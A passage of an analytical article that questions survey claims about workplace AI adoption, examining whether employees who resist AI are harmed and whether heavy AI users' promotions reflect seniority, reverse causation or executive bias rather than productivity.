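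The studies by Microsoft, Gartner and Glean offer reasonable grounds for giving employees training, better tools or a say in the project, which is less drastic than dismissing people and easier to reverse. But none of the studies tested these remedies by giving them to some employees at random and withholding them from others, so they don't show how much resistance each remedy would remove.

### Whether resisting harms the resisters

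The main evidence that resisting AI backfires on employees is Dan Schawbel's finding that super-users were around three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a pay rise in the past year. In one place, Writer's article changes this to a raise *or* a promotion, which is a much more common outcome.

Neither the press release nor the article gives the underlying percentages, so "three times" could mean 30% compared with 10%, or 6% compared with 2%. Neither explains how Writer and Workplace Intelligence defined super-users. If the definition included ambition, confidence or a positive attitude to work, some link with promotion would be unsurprising.

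The promotion may also have come first and led to heavier AI use. Writer asked about rewards over the past year and about AI use at the time of the survey. Someone who became a manager last spring might have started using AI heavily in the summer because the new job involved more writing and analysis or came with better tools.

Seniority could explain much of the gap. Gartner found that 73% of highly productive AI users were managers or executives, and said that companies often give other staff too little support. Suppose three quarters of Writer's super-users were managers, compared with a quarter of the slow adopters, and managers were four times as likely to have received both rewards. A difference that large is possible because many promotions turn people into managers. Super-users would then be about 1.9 times as likely as slow adopters to have received both, even if AI use had no effect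 on careers.

That illustration gets about halfway to Schawbel's figure, and other differences could account for the rest. Growing companies promote more people and can afford better AI. Some departments may offer both faster promotion and more work that suits AI. Ambition, which TechCentral mentioned, would also affect both promotion and AI use. To separate these differences from the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare people with similar jobs, employers and past performance, and preferably know who used AI before anyone was promoted.

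AI use probably helps some careers, and that may be because super-users get more done. In Writer's survey, 87% of executives said super-users were at least five times as productive as employees who weren't embracing AI. The employees' own figures suggest a much smaller advantage. In a 40-hour week, saving nine hours instead of two would make someone roughly 17% to 23% more productive, depending on whether they use the time to do more work. Better work could add to that, but it would have to be much better to match the executives' estimate.

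Executives who believe that super-users have a fivefold advantage may promote them whether or not the advantage exists. Writer reports that 92% of executives are cultivating an "AI elite". In such a company, an employee could be promoted for using AI because the boss likes to see it, even if it doesn't improve their work. An employee thinking only of their own career might not care why they were promoted, but the reason matters to a company that wants to promote its best people.

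The comparison is also meant to warn saboteurs, but it doesn't identify them. Slow adopters aren't necessarily saboteurs, and Writer's definition of sabotage can include a super-user with an unapproved ChatGPT account. Among the most successful AI users in the Glean survey, more than half broke the rules on tools, and 36% hid how much AI was helping them. Some of the promoted super-users may well be among the 29% of employees Writer counts as saboteurs.

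Open refusal is riskier, at least at a company like IgniteTech. An employee who quietly uses a forbidden tool and hands in good work may be more likely to get a pay rise, until some of the data leaks.
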